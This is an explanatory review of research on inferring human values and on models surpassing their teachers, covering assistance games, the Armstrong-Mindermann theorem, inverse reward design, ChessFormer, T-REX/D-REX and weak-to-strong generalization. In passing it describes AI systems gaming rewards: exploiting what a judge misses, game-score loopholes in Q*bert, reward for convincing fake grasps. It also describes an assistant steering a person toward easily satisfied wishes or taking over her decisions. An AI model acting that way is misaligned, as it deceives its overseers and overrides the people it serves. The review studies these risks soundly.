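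Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the pair's total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds. Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair averages at least 1 − 1/e of that benchmark, or about 63%. Over T rounds, the average shortfall from this level shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, halving it takes only four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 63% unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

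The guarantee requires a finite number of preferences and actions. The preferences can change, but how they change must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant's behaviour can't influence them. The person must also follow a particular kind of learning algorithm, and the assistant must see the true reward after each round. This last assumption leaves out much of the difficulty in outer alignment. With a real user, the assistant would probably have to rely on a rating, and the user may be wrong about how good the help was.

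### Applying it to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to train a language model this way, and AssistanceZero itself isn't one. The actions would be messages, and written task descriptions would replace the house plans. One language model would play the user, and another would read the hidden description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since a first message rarely contains everything that matters, the assistant would do better by asking questions. For programming, the goal could be to pass a set of tests that the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would earn reward for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

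An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score if the judge noticed the deception. That removes one incentive to deceive, but the judge is now the teacher, so the assistant could instead gain by exploiting what the judge fails to notice.

Training at scale on this plan still appears to be a proposal. Reviewing earlier work, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues name two algorithms for assistance games that perform well in practice, AssistanceZero and one from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Laidlaw and colleagues group the 2018 paper with work on small problems, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer.

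## Separating values from mistakes: the Armstrong-Mindermann theorem

If a building assistant in Minecraft misunderstands what the player wants, the player can break the block and carry on. A system that runs a company or plans a city would act on its model of what people want where nobody can easily check it. Such a system needs robust preferences, meaning ones that stay correct when a more capable system acts on them.

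More data won't necessarily provide them. In 2015 Christiano described the "easy goal inference problem". Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including how she would answer any question. The problem is to use this table to find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. This is easy only compared with the real problem, where data and computing power are limited. Christiano thought researchers had made very little headway on the general case.

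The table predicts the person perfectly, but a system that acts on those predictions only imitates her. To do better than her, the system has to decide which of her actions were mistakes, so any improvement depends on its model of mistakes. If it counts too few actions as mistakes, it repeats her errors, and if it counts too many, it overrules things she cares about. The system can't use predictive accuracy, the usual guide in machine learning, to identify the mistakes, because the table is equally accurate whichever actions we call mistakes.

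### Four explanations of a lost chess game

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function R gives every action in every state a value between −1 and 1. The planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. The policy π is what the person does, which the learner can observe. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

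p(R) = π.

The learner knows π and has to find both p and R, which is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to identify them.

Suppose Anna loses a game of chess because she moves her queen to a square where a bishop can take it. Most people would say that she wanted to win and overlooked the bishop. But Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three other explanations, which they call degenerate:

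- Anna is fully rational. R is 1 for each move she made and 0 for every other move, and her planner picks the move with the highest value. She put her queen there because she wanted it there.
- Anna is fully anti-rational. R is −1 for each move she made and 0 for every other move, and her planner picks the move with the lowest value.
- Anna is indifferent. R is 0 everywhere, and her planner produces these moves whatever she values.

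A fourth explanation reverses both parts of the sensible one. Anna wanted to lose, but her planner aims for the opposite of what she values, so she tried to win and overlooked the bishop.

Watching more games can't show which explanation is right, because they can all predict the same moves in every position Anna might face. But they imply different ways to help her. A coach who believes the sensible explanation would warn her about the bishop, one who thinks she is fully rational would leave her alone, and one who thinks she wanted to lose would help her lose. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where the choice between two theories that always make the same predictions doesn't matter in practice.

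Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house and decides to call Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

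### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, scientists' usual preference for simpler theories, doesn't exclude the degenerate explanations, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A learner with a simplicity prior gives an explanation a lower probability the longer this program is, typically halving the probability for each extra bit.

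The proof has three steps.

1. Applying p to R produces π. A program that describes a compatible explanation therefore becomes a program for the policy with a short addition, so no compatible explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself.
2. Short additions also work in the other direction. "Ignore the reward and do what π does" defines the indifferent planner. "Return 1 if this is the action π takes, and 0 otherwise" defines the fully rational person's reward function, and a planner that picks the highest value takes a few lines of code. Changing the signs gives the anti-rational explanation.
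3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the policy, and no explanation is much shorter than the policy. So the degenerate explanations are among the simplest.

Suppose the shortest description of Anna's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each addition takes at most 200 bits. Every compatible explanation then takes at least 999,800 bits, and each degenerate one takes at most 1,000,200. If the sensible explanation needs another 50,000 bits to record which moves were mistakes and how serious they were, a simplicity prior practically rules it out.

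The explanation in which Anna wanted to lose is about as long as the sensible one, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a small, fixed number of bits. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

The paper also adapts a result by Everitt and colleagues about how much harm this could do. Regret is how much less reward the assistant's policy earns than the best possible policy would. If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

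### What the theorem doesn't show

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to include many details about human biases. An irrelevant number can change how much people are willing to pay for something, and this anchoring effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and one person's answer can change with the order of the questions, so choosing one answer adds information that isn't in the policy. The conjecture is plausible, and the result about reversed values doesn't depend on it.

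How small these additions are depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, and the proof would fail there. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the language can express the basic operations they use briefly. One peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the submitted version set no upper limit on the size of these additions, but still expected the central claim to hold.

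Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent explanation is still among the simplest when the measure of simplicity includes running time, because that explanation takes about as long to run as the policy. The other two degenerate explanations are also among the simplest if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. But according to an editor's note to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a less technical account of the theorem, the proof doesn't clearly extend to every technique that machine learning uses to favour simple models.

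The theorem is also only about behaviour. If we could read the algorithm in Alice's head, we might learn whether she was estimating the odds or Bob's mood, but we would still have to assume that the parts of the algorithm represent what they appear to represent.

The theorem shows that a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to value and what counts as a roughly rational decision, and that observation alone can't supply them. It doesn't show that inferring values is hopeless. In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader argues that plenty of natural assumptions are available. For example, somebody who makes a sandwich with a kitchen knife, when they could have stabbed themselves, presumably didn't want to be stabbed, which is enough to reject the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. Armstrong replies that particular explanations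 are easy to reject, but a huge number of wrong ones remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thinks that adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the right reward function by hand. The reader isn't convinced, and neither of them has a test that would settle the disagreement.

### Assumptions that people share

People infer each other's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and since their theorem applies to people too, they conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A machine with the same assumptions could presumably infer goals as well as people do. But people use these assumptions to judge others much like themselves in familiar situations, and robust preferences must also hold in situations that no person has ever had to judge.

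*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) turns some of these assumptions into a program. Its simulated person plans only a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. The person can also confuse the goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" instead of "pear", or take the wrong action by accident. To infer a goal, the program calculates how likely a person with these weaknesses would be to act as observed under each possible goal.

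In one experiment, participants watched a character in a maze try to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the character used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, so it could no longer reach that gem. As soon as it opened the first door, participants concluded that it wanted the red gem, and the program made the same inference. The usual noisily rational model instead gave more probability to the yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key, because this model assumes that the character has planned the whole route.

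Across 16 videos, the program's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average human judgement. When the character made only accidental moves, simpler models did slightly better. The designers also supplied the list of possible goals and the kinds of mistake, so the study shows that a program can use assumptions like ours once somebody has identified them.

Anna could also say, "I didn't see the bishop." In Christiano's table, this remark is one more thing she does, and the fully rational explanation can cover it by adding that she values saying so. The remark becomes evidence about the game only if we assume that people usually describe their mistakes honestly and correctly. That assumption is reasonable for chess, but less reasonable for mistakes that people can't see or don't want to admit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases.

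A bias can even help the learner infer what a person prefers, if the learner knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two possible rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the learner can't tell which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner their preference.

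### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers can't list every human bias, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that assumes she is noisily rational can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. A learner that attributes the delay to a preference for immediate rewards may infer that she likes writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

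Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Once the network imitates how a person plans, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the policy matches the person's behaviour on a new map.

This requires the person to plan in the same way on similar tasks. That isn't enough, because a person whose values and planning are both reversed on every task would fit the data equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore tried two further assumptions. In one, the learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and inferred the rest. In the other, it was given none of them, but the network started out as a nearly perfect planner and then adapted to the person.

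They tested both on small maps with 12 simulated people. One planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to give in to nearby temptations. Half of them also acted partly at random. The scores are the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function, averaged over all 12 people.

| How the learner modelled the person | Share of available reward |
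| --- | --- |
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near perfect planning and adapts | 86.4% |
| Network that adapts without either assumption | 2.6% |
| Exact planning program that assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% |

The 2.6% is close to what we would expect from the theorem. How well a method predicted the simulated person's actions was a very poor guide to whether it had inferred what the person wanted. When the person planned perfectly, the network without either assumption predicted 72.4% of their actions on new maps, more than any other method, yet the reward function it inferred was almost worthless. The exact program predicted only 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions were often equally good, but planning with its inferred reward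 function obtained 98.1% of the available reward.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the biases helped, but not enough to make up for using an approximate network instead of an exact planning program. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9% and the exact program scored 98.1%. This comparison favours the exact program because its assumptions about that person were correct. Its score fell to 8.7% when an otherwise perfect planner acted partly at random. All of these results come from simulations, and real people probably make different kinds of mistake in different kinds of task.

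### When the model is slightly wrong

Any model of human mistakes will be at least a little wrong. It would matter less if small errors in the model led only to small errors in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors do no harm. The person has a true reward function R* and behaves according to some model g. The learner assumes a different model, f, and settles on a reward function R′ that explains what it sees, so that

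f(R′) = g(R*).

The error is harmless if R′ always ranks policies in the same order as R*. A wrong value for β, the reliability of a noisily rational person, is harmless because it only scales all the inferred rewards up or down.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then measured how large the harmful errors can be. Numerical difference is a misleading measure of the distance between reward functions, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking of policies, while two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close and rank policies in opposite orders. The paper instead uses a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the rankings are identical. The assumed model f is ε-robust to g if the distance between R′ and R* can never exceed ε.

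Their analysis suggests that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. Among other cases, they studied wrong discount factors, which can mislead an assistant even in a simple choice. For example, Anna can have 10 points today or finish a job application that will be worth 25 points to her in ten days. She discounts by 10% a day, so the application is worth 25 × 0.9¹⁰, or 8.7 points, to her now, and she takes the 10. An assistant that assumes she discounts by 1% a day concludes that the application can't be worth more than about 11 points when she finishes it. If it could arrange either the application or something else worth 15 points to her on the same day, it would wrongly choose the 15 points.

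These results concern the worst case. If a model isn't robust, some reward functions will lead to large errors, but typical ones may not. Prior knowledge can exclude some bad cases, and Skalse and Abate's definitions allow for this by restricting which reward functions count as possible. The worst case matters more for a very capable system, though, because the system may act on a mistaken value in situations where the error is largest.

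### Treating a stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a cautious alternative that relies on a much narrower assumption about mistakes. Suppose a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross a map to reach a target. She has only maps with dirt and grass in mind, so she never thinks about lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally treats lava as worth 0 and walks through it. With inverse reward design, the robot instead treats the reward function as evidence of what she wants, given the situations she wrote it for.

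The robot gives each possible true reward function w a probability

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w̃; w, M)) / Z(w).

- w̃ is the reward function the designer wrote, and M is the set of situations she had in mind.
- P(w) is the prior probability of w.
- V(w̃; w, M) is how well a robot that pursues w̃ does in M, judged by w.
- β measures how reliably the designer chooses a reward function that works well in M.
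- Z(w) is the sum of the exponential term over all the reward functions she could have written.

This is the noisily rational model again, applied to a single action, the designer's choice of a reward function. There is no lava in M, so neither V nor Z depends on the value w gives to lava. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward function she wrote, and it keeps its prior belief.

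Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose each square of dirt is worth −1 point. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and three of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10 points per square. On average the direct route is worth −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that maximises its average reward crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for bad cases. In the worst case the direct route is worth −34 and the detour is still worth −10, so the robot takes the detour.

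The robot has no evidence about bridges either, so it would also go round a bridge, and would lose 6 points each time if the bridge is actually free to cross. Outside a small test world, almost every situation contains something the designer didn't foresee, so a robot that always plans for the worst may be unable to do much. It could ask about each new thing, but this takes up the designer's time.

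The method also has gaps. A robot that mistakes lava for reddish dirt won't realise that it has met anything new. And if the designer's maps did contain lava but she forgot to mention it, the robot will take the omission as evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

### Preferences that people haven't formed yet

All these methods assume that the person has definite wishes and that the learner only has to find them. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person wants isn't well defined. Because evolution produced the human brain, the most principled answer to what the brain optimises may be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone hopes to learn from the table.

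Even a clear wish can become unclear when the world changes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong calls this model splintering. It happens when the concepts behind a goal break down, as the concept of the ether did in physics. For example, a patient may always have wanted to "talk to a doctor" without having to decide whether a medical chatbot counts. Her past behaviour may not contain the answer, because she hasn't formed one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists changing preferences among the problems with aligning AI to what people prefer, and questions whether preferences are the right way to define values.

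If the answer doesn't exist yet, somebody has to construct it. Armstrong's research agenda, the subject of a Future of Life Institute podcast, is to synthesise a person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale for ranking outcomes. Christiano has favoured defining what a person wants as the result of deliberation. The patient would get more information, time and help, and her considered answer would be taken as what she wants. This doesn't require a complete theory of her mistakes, because she corrects them herself as she thinks.

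But the result may depend on how the deliberation goes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the order of the arguments affects the conclusion, whoever chooses the order partly decides what the person ends up wanting.

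That is especially risky if the assistant does the arranging. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that can change how a person behaves. If it assigns even a small probability to the changed behaviour reflecting what the person really wants, it may gain by pushing them towards wishes that are very easy to satisfy. Knowing the person's true values doesn't fully solve this. Suppose Anna, left alone, would achieve 6 out of 10 points by her own standards. An assistant that took over her decisions could achieve all 10, so maximising her reward means taking control away from her. She might object to that more than to missing out on the other 4 points, but Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism does not yet include a concept of self-determination.

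## Surpassing the demonstrators: a chess model and ranked demonstrations

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a teacher's mistakes from the teacher's values, but random mistakes are easier to handle because they don't repeat. If a hundred chess players face the same position and those who blunder all choose different bad moves, the most popular move may well be a good one.

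In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found an exception to the rule that an imitator is only as good as its teachers. They trained a chess model, ChessFormer, only to imitate human games, and two of its three versions played better than any player in their training data.

### Chess from written records

ChessFormer has 50 million parameters and learned by predicting the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The records came from about a billion games on the chess site Lichess. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained three versions, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

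They rated the models with Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo, by having them play Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. Stockfish first played several hundred games against Maia bots, which imitate human players of known ratings, and these games gave its levels 1, 3 and 5 ratings of about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five attempts.

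The versions capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the version capped at 1000. A player rated 450 points above an opponent would expect to score roughly 93% against them. The version capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

### From an average to a vote

Suppose the data come from k players, and player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that fits the games perfectly learns the average of their probabilities,

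f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x).

If the model draws its moves from this average, its expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's. This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1, which assumes that all the players meet the same positions equally often.

But a developer can change how the model uses the learned probabilities by adjusting its temperature, τ, which controls how often it picks unlikely options. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as τ approaches zero the model almost always plays the likeliest move. This is in effect a vote, because the likeliest move is the one with the most support among the players. ChessFormer surpassed its teachers only at low temperatures, and the ratings of about 1500 are for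 τ = 0.001.

Suppose each player plays the best move in a position 40% of the time and each of six other moves 10% of the time. At τ = 1, the model also plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for the best move and 0.1² = 0.01 for each of the others, so the model plays the best move 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of the time. As τ approaches zero, this share approaches 100%.

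Now suppose one of the six is a tempting capture that loses a piece, and each player makes it 45% of the time. They still play the best move 40% of the time, and the other five moves share the remaining 15%. At a low temperature the model always plays the capture, so in this position it does worse than every player it learned from.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can beat even a single teacher who knows the best move but sometimes acts at random. A model can also combine teachers who know different things. If five players each understand a different part of the game and choose at random among ten moves elsewhere, the best move in any position has an average probability of 28% across the players, and each of the other moves has 8%.

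The imitation objective still limits the learner to its teachers' level. The improvement comes from changing how the model picks moves after training.

### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the version capped at 1000 played against Stockfish's level 1. In each position, they compared the model's move at τ = 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at τ = 1. On average, Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning was 39.95% for the low-temperature moves and 37.80% for the others, a difference of 2.15 percentage points. Much of this difference came from a small share of positions, some with gains of more than five points. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, which the vote removes.

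They think the version capped at 1500 failed because its teachers were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. To check, they measured entropy, which is higher when players spread their choices more evenly over the legal moves. Entropy fell as the rating cap rose.

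This is weak evidence for their explanation, since there are only three datasets. Most positions after move 16 occur only once, so the measure misses much of the middle of the game. It also counts a choice between two good openings as diversity. Two models trained on different data both reached about 1500, which would also be consistent with a limit on how well a network of this size can play without seeing the board.

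The paper also states that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### When the teachers share a mistake

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. They trained language models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

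People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it, so a vote among them can give the wrong answer. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, because most of the text on each subject then comes from people who understand it. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

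The hardest questions required two facts that were each known to some expert, but no expert knew both. For example, one expert might know who wrote a song and another where the songwriter was born. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly.

Independent errors are hard to find when the teachers are themselves language models. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much a group's votes are worth. If the correlation between any two votes is ρ, then n votes concentrate about as well as

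n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.65. Here the models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

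### Learning from a ranking

A vote can only choose among moves that the teachers make. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) instead learns what improves from the teachers' worse attempts to their better ones. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave it demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns a reward for each state from this ranking, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy on that reward.

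The reward network trains on pairs of demonstrations using the Bradley-Terry loss from RLHF, but the ranking replaces a person's choice between clips. The loss is low when the higher-ranked demonstration gets the larger total reward. In ordinary IRL, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, but here it gives a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so training moves away from it.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player destroys bricks with a ball. Suppose three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, destroy 5, 15 and 30 bricks. A reward for each brick explains this ranking and also gives a higher score to an attempt that destroys 200, so reinforcement learning can aim for a result nobody demonstrated. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which gives the learner little reason to go further.

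For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations from a partly trained program and ranked them by their true scores. They masked the on-screen score, so the reward network had to rely on other signs of progress. Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, but cutting them into short clips produces thousands of training examples. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

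### Making the ranking with noise

T-REX needs somebody to rank the demonstrations, while D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) makes its own ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a policy by behaviour cloning, then replaced a share of its actions with random ones. In Atari they used shares of 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each. D-REX ranks runs with fewer random actions higher, and T-REX learns a reward from that ranking.

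This assumes that the clone is clearly better than random play and gets steadily worse as noise increases. It nearly always did in their tests. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that the assumption may fail in more complex tasks.

The two experiments used different demonstrations, so the table gives the best one for each.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
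| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX in six of seven. These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because the score for each game is the average from the best of three training runs.

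T-REX also did well with imperfect rankings. When paid workers compared the same Atari demonstrations, their majority choices were right for only 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

On a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah, the best demonstration in the weakest set covered a distance of 12.5, and T-REX covered 46.9. The demonstrations in this set showed the robot crawling, and T-REX produced a faster crawl. D-REX also beat the best demonstration on HalfCheetah and Hopper. But on the four-legged Ant, T-REX covered only 7.3, while the best demonstration in the better set covered 54.6. The learned reward was only weakly related to the true one.

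### Beyond the range of the demonstrations

T-REX's reward for Pong was higher for long games without a clear winner. All its demonstrations were losses, and a longer loss is probably a closer one, so length indicated better play among them. This no longer holds once the player can win quickly. Gao and colleagues suspected a similar problem in reward models whose scores rise with answer length without limit.

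T-REX scored nothing in Hero, a maze game with several objectives. When it learned from human beginners' demonstrations, it beat the beginners in three of the five games tested but scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best beginner scored 2,600 points.

The largest gains in the table are also doubtful. In Q*bert, T-REX's policy learned a repeatable way to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge. No demonstration contained this trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. D-REX's policy used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both count as successes because performance is measured by the game's score, but a designer who wanted the policy to play the levels properly might not count them.

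Brown, Goo and Niekum proved a condition under which a learner is guaranteed to beat the demonstrators' average:

J* − J(demonstrators) > e + 2m / (1 − γ).

J* is the best possible return, γ is the discount factor, m is the largest error in the learned reward in any state, and e measures how far the learner's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.99 and m = 0.01, the last term is 2. If J* is 10 and e is 1, the guarantee holds only if the demonstrators average less than 7. If m is 0.05 instead, the last term is 10 and the demonstrators must average below −1.

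The condition is therefore easiest to meet when the teacher is poor. It also depends on the largest error in *any* state, including states that no demonstration reached. The learner visits such states when it surpasses the demonstrations, and nobody has data to check the reward there.

### Errors that a ranking can't reveal

T-REX can overcome some weaknesses that all its teachers share. None of the Breakout players was good, but they differed enough to show what better play looks like. But T-REX can't correct a mistake the teachers share about what counts as better. If raters mistake a robot hand in front of the camera for a grasp, they will rank the most convincing fakes highest, and extrapolating from those rankings will produce even more convincing fakes.

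D-REX can even reward a habit that does harm. Suppose a driver always brakes before a bend that is safe at full speed. The clone brakes there too, but as noise increases, it brakes less often and crashes more, so the runs with the unnecessary braking rank highest. The reward network may then learn to reward the braking itself.

### Constrained hands and amplified teachers

Sometimes the teacher knows what to do but has poor controls. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people who moved a robot arm with a joystick that could control only some of its movements at a time. Their method lets the robot look for shorter routes instead of copying each action. A real arm using this method finished the task in 12 seconds, ten times faster than with behaviour cloning.

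For language models, *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) continues a trend between two versions of a model. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities on its own answers, as DeepSeek's student did. The new method, ExOPD, also uses an earlier reference model and pushes the student further in the direction in which the teacher differs from it. Leaving out the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to one, the student's target for a token is

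reference · (teacher / reference)^λ.

At λ = 1 this is the teacher's probability. *ErrOPD* (2026), a study of when such training passes on a teacher's errors, gives the default λ as 1.25. With that default, if the reference gives a token 10% and the teacher gives it 20%, the student's target is about 24%.

ExOPD consistently did better than ordinary distillation on mathematics and programming tasks. But the formula treats every difference between the teacher and the reference as an improvement. If the teacher's training also doubled the probability of a flattering phrase, ExOPD would train the student to use it about 2.4 times as often as the reference model does.

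## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

ChessFormer learned chess only from the games of weak players, and it surpassed them because their random mistakes cancelled out. A large language model, by contrast, has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so it may represent the difference between honest and dishonest answers better than its teacher can judge it. The teacher's labels might then only need to indicate which part of that knowledge to use. Training on these labels could correct a mistake that a single teacher makes every time, unlike a vote among many teachers.

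Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The title refers to a strong model training on a weaker model's labels and performing better than those labels.

### A small model in place of a person

If an AI system writes a million lines of complicated code, people can't reliably judge whether it is safe, and there are usually no correct answers to check their judgements against. Burns and colleagues therefore studied an analogous setup, in which a small model stands in for the person and a large model stands in for the more capable system, on tasks where the researchers have the correct answers.

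Each experiment has three training runs:

1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels for half of the data. This model is the teacher, and its predictions on the other half are the weak labels.
2. They train the large model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, roughly what the student could achieve with a perfect teacher.

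The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

### Results from 2023

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which developers have long since replaced, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and similar subjects. The chess task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The reward-modelling task used comparisons that OpenAI collected to train ChatGPT's reward models.

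| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
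| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added about 0.1 to 0.2 |

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels training data for a slightly larger one, which then labels new data for the next. In chess, this worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels. It made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

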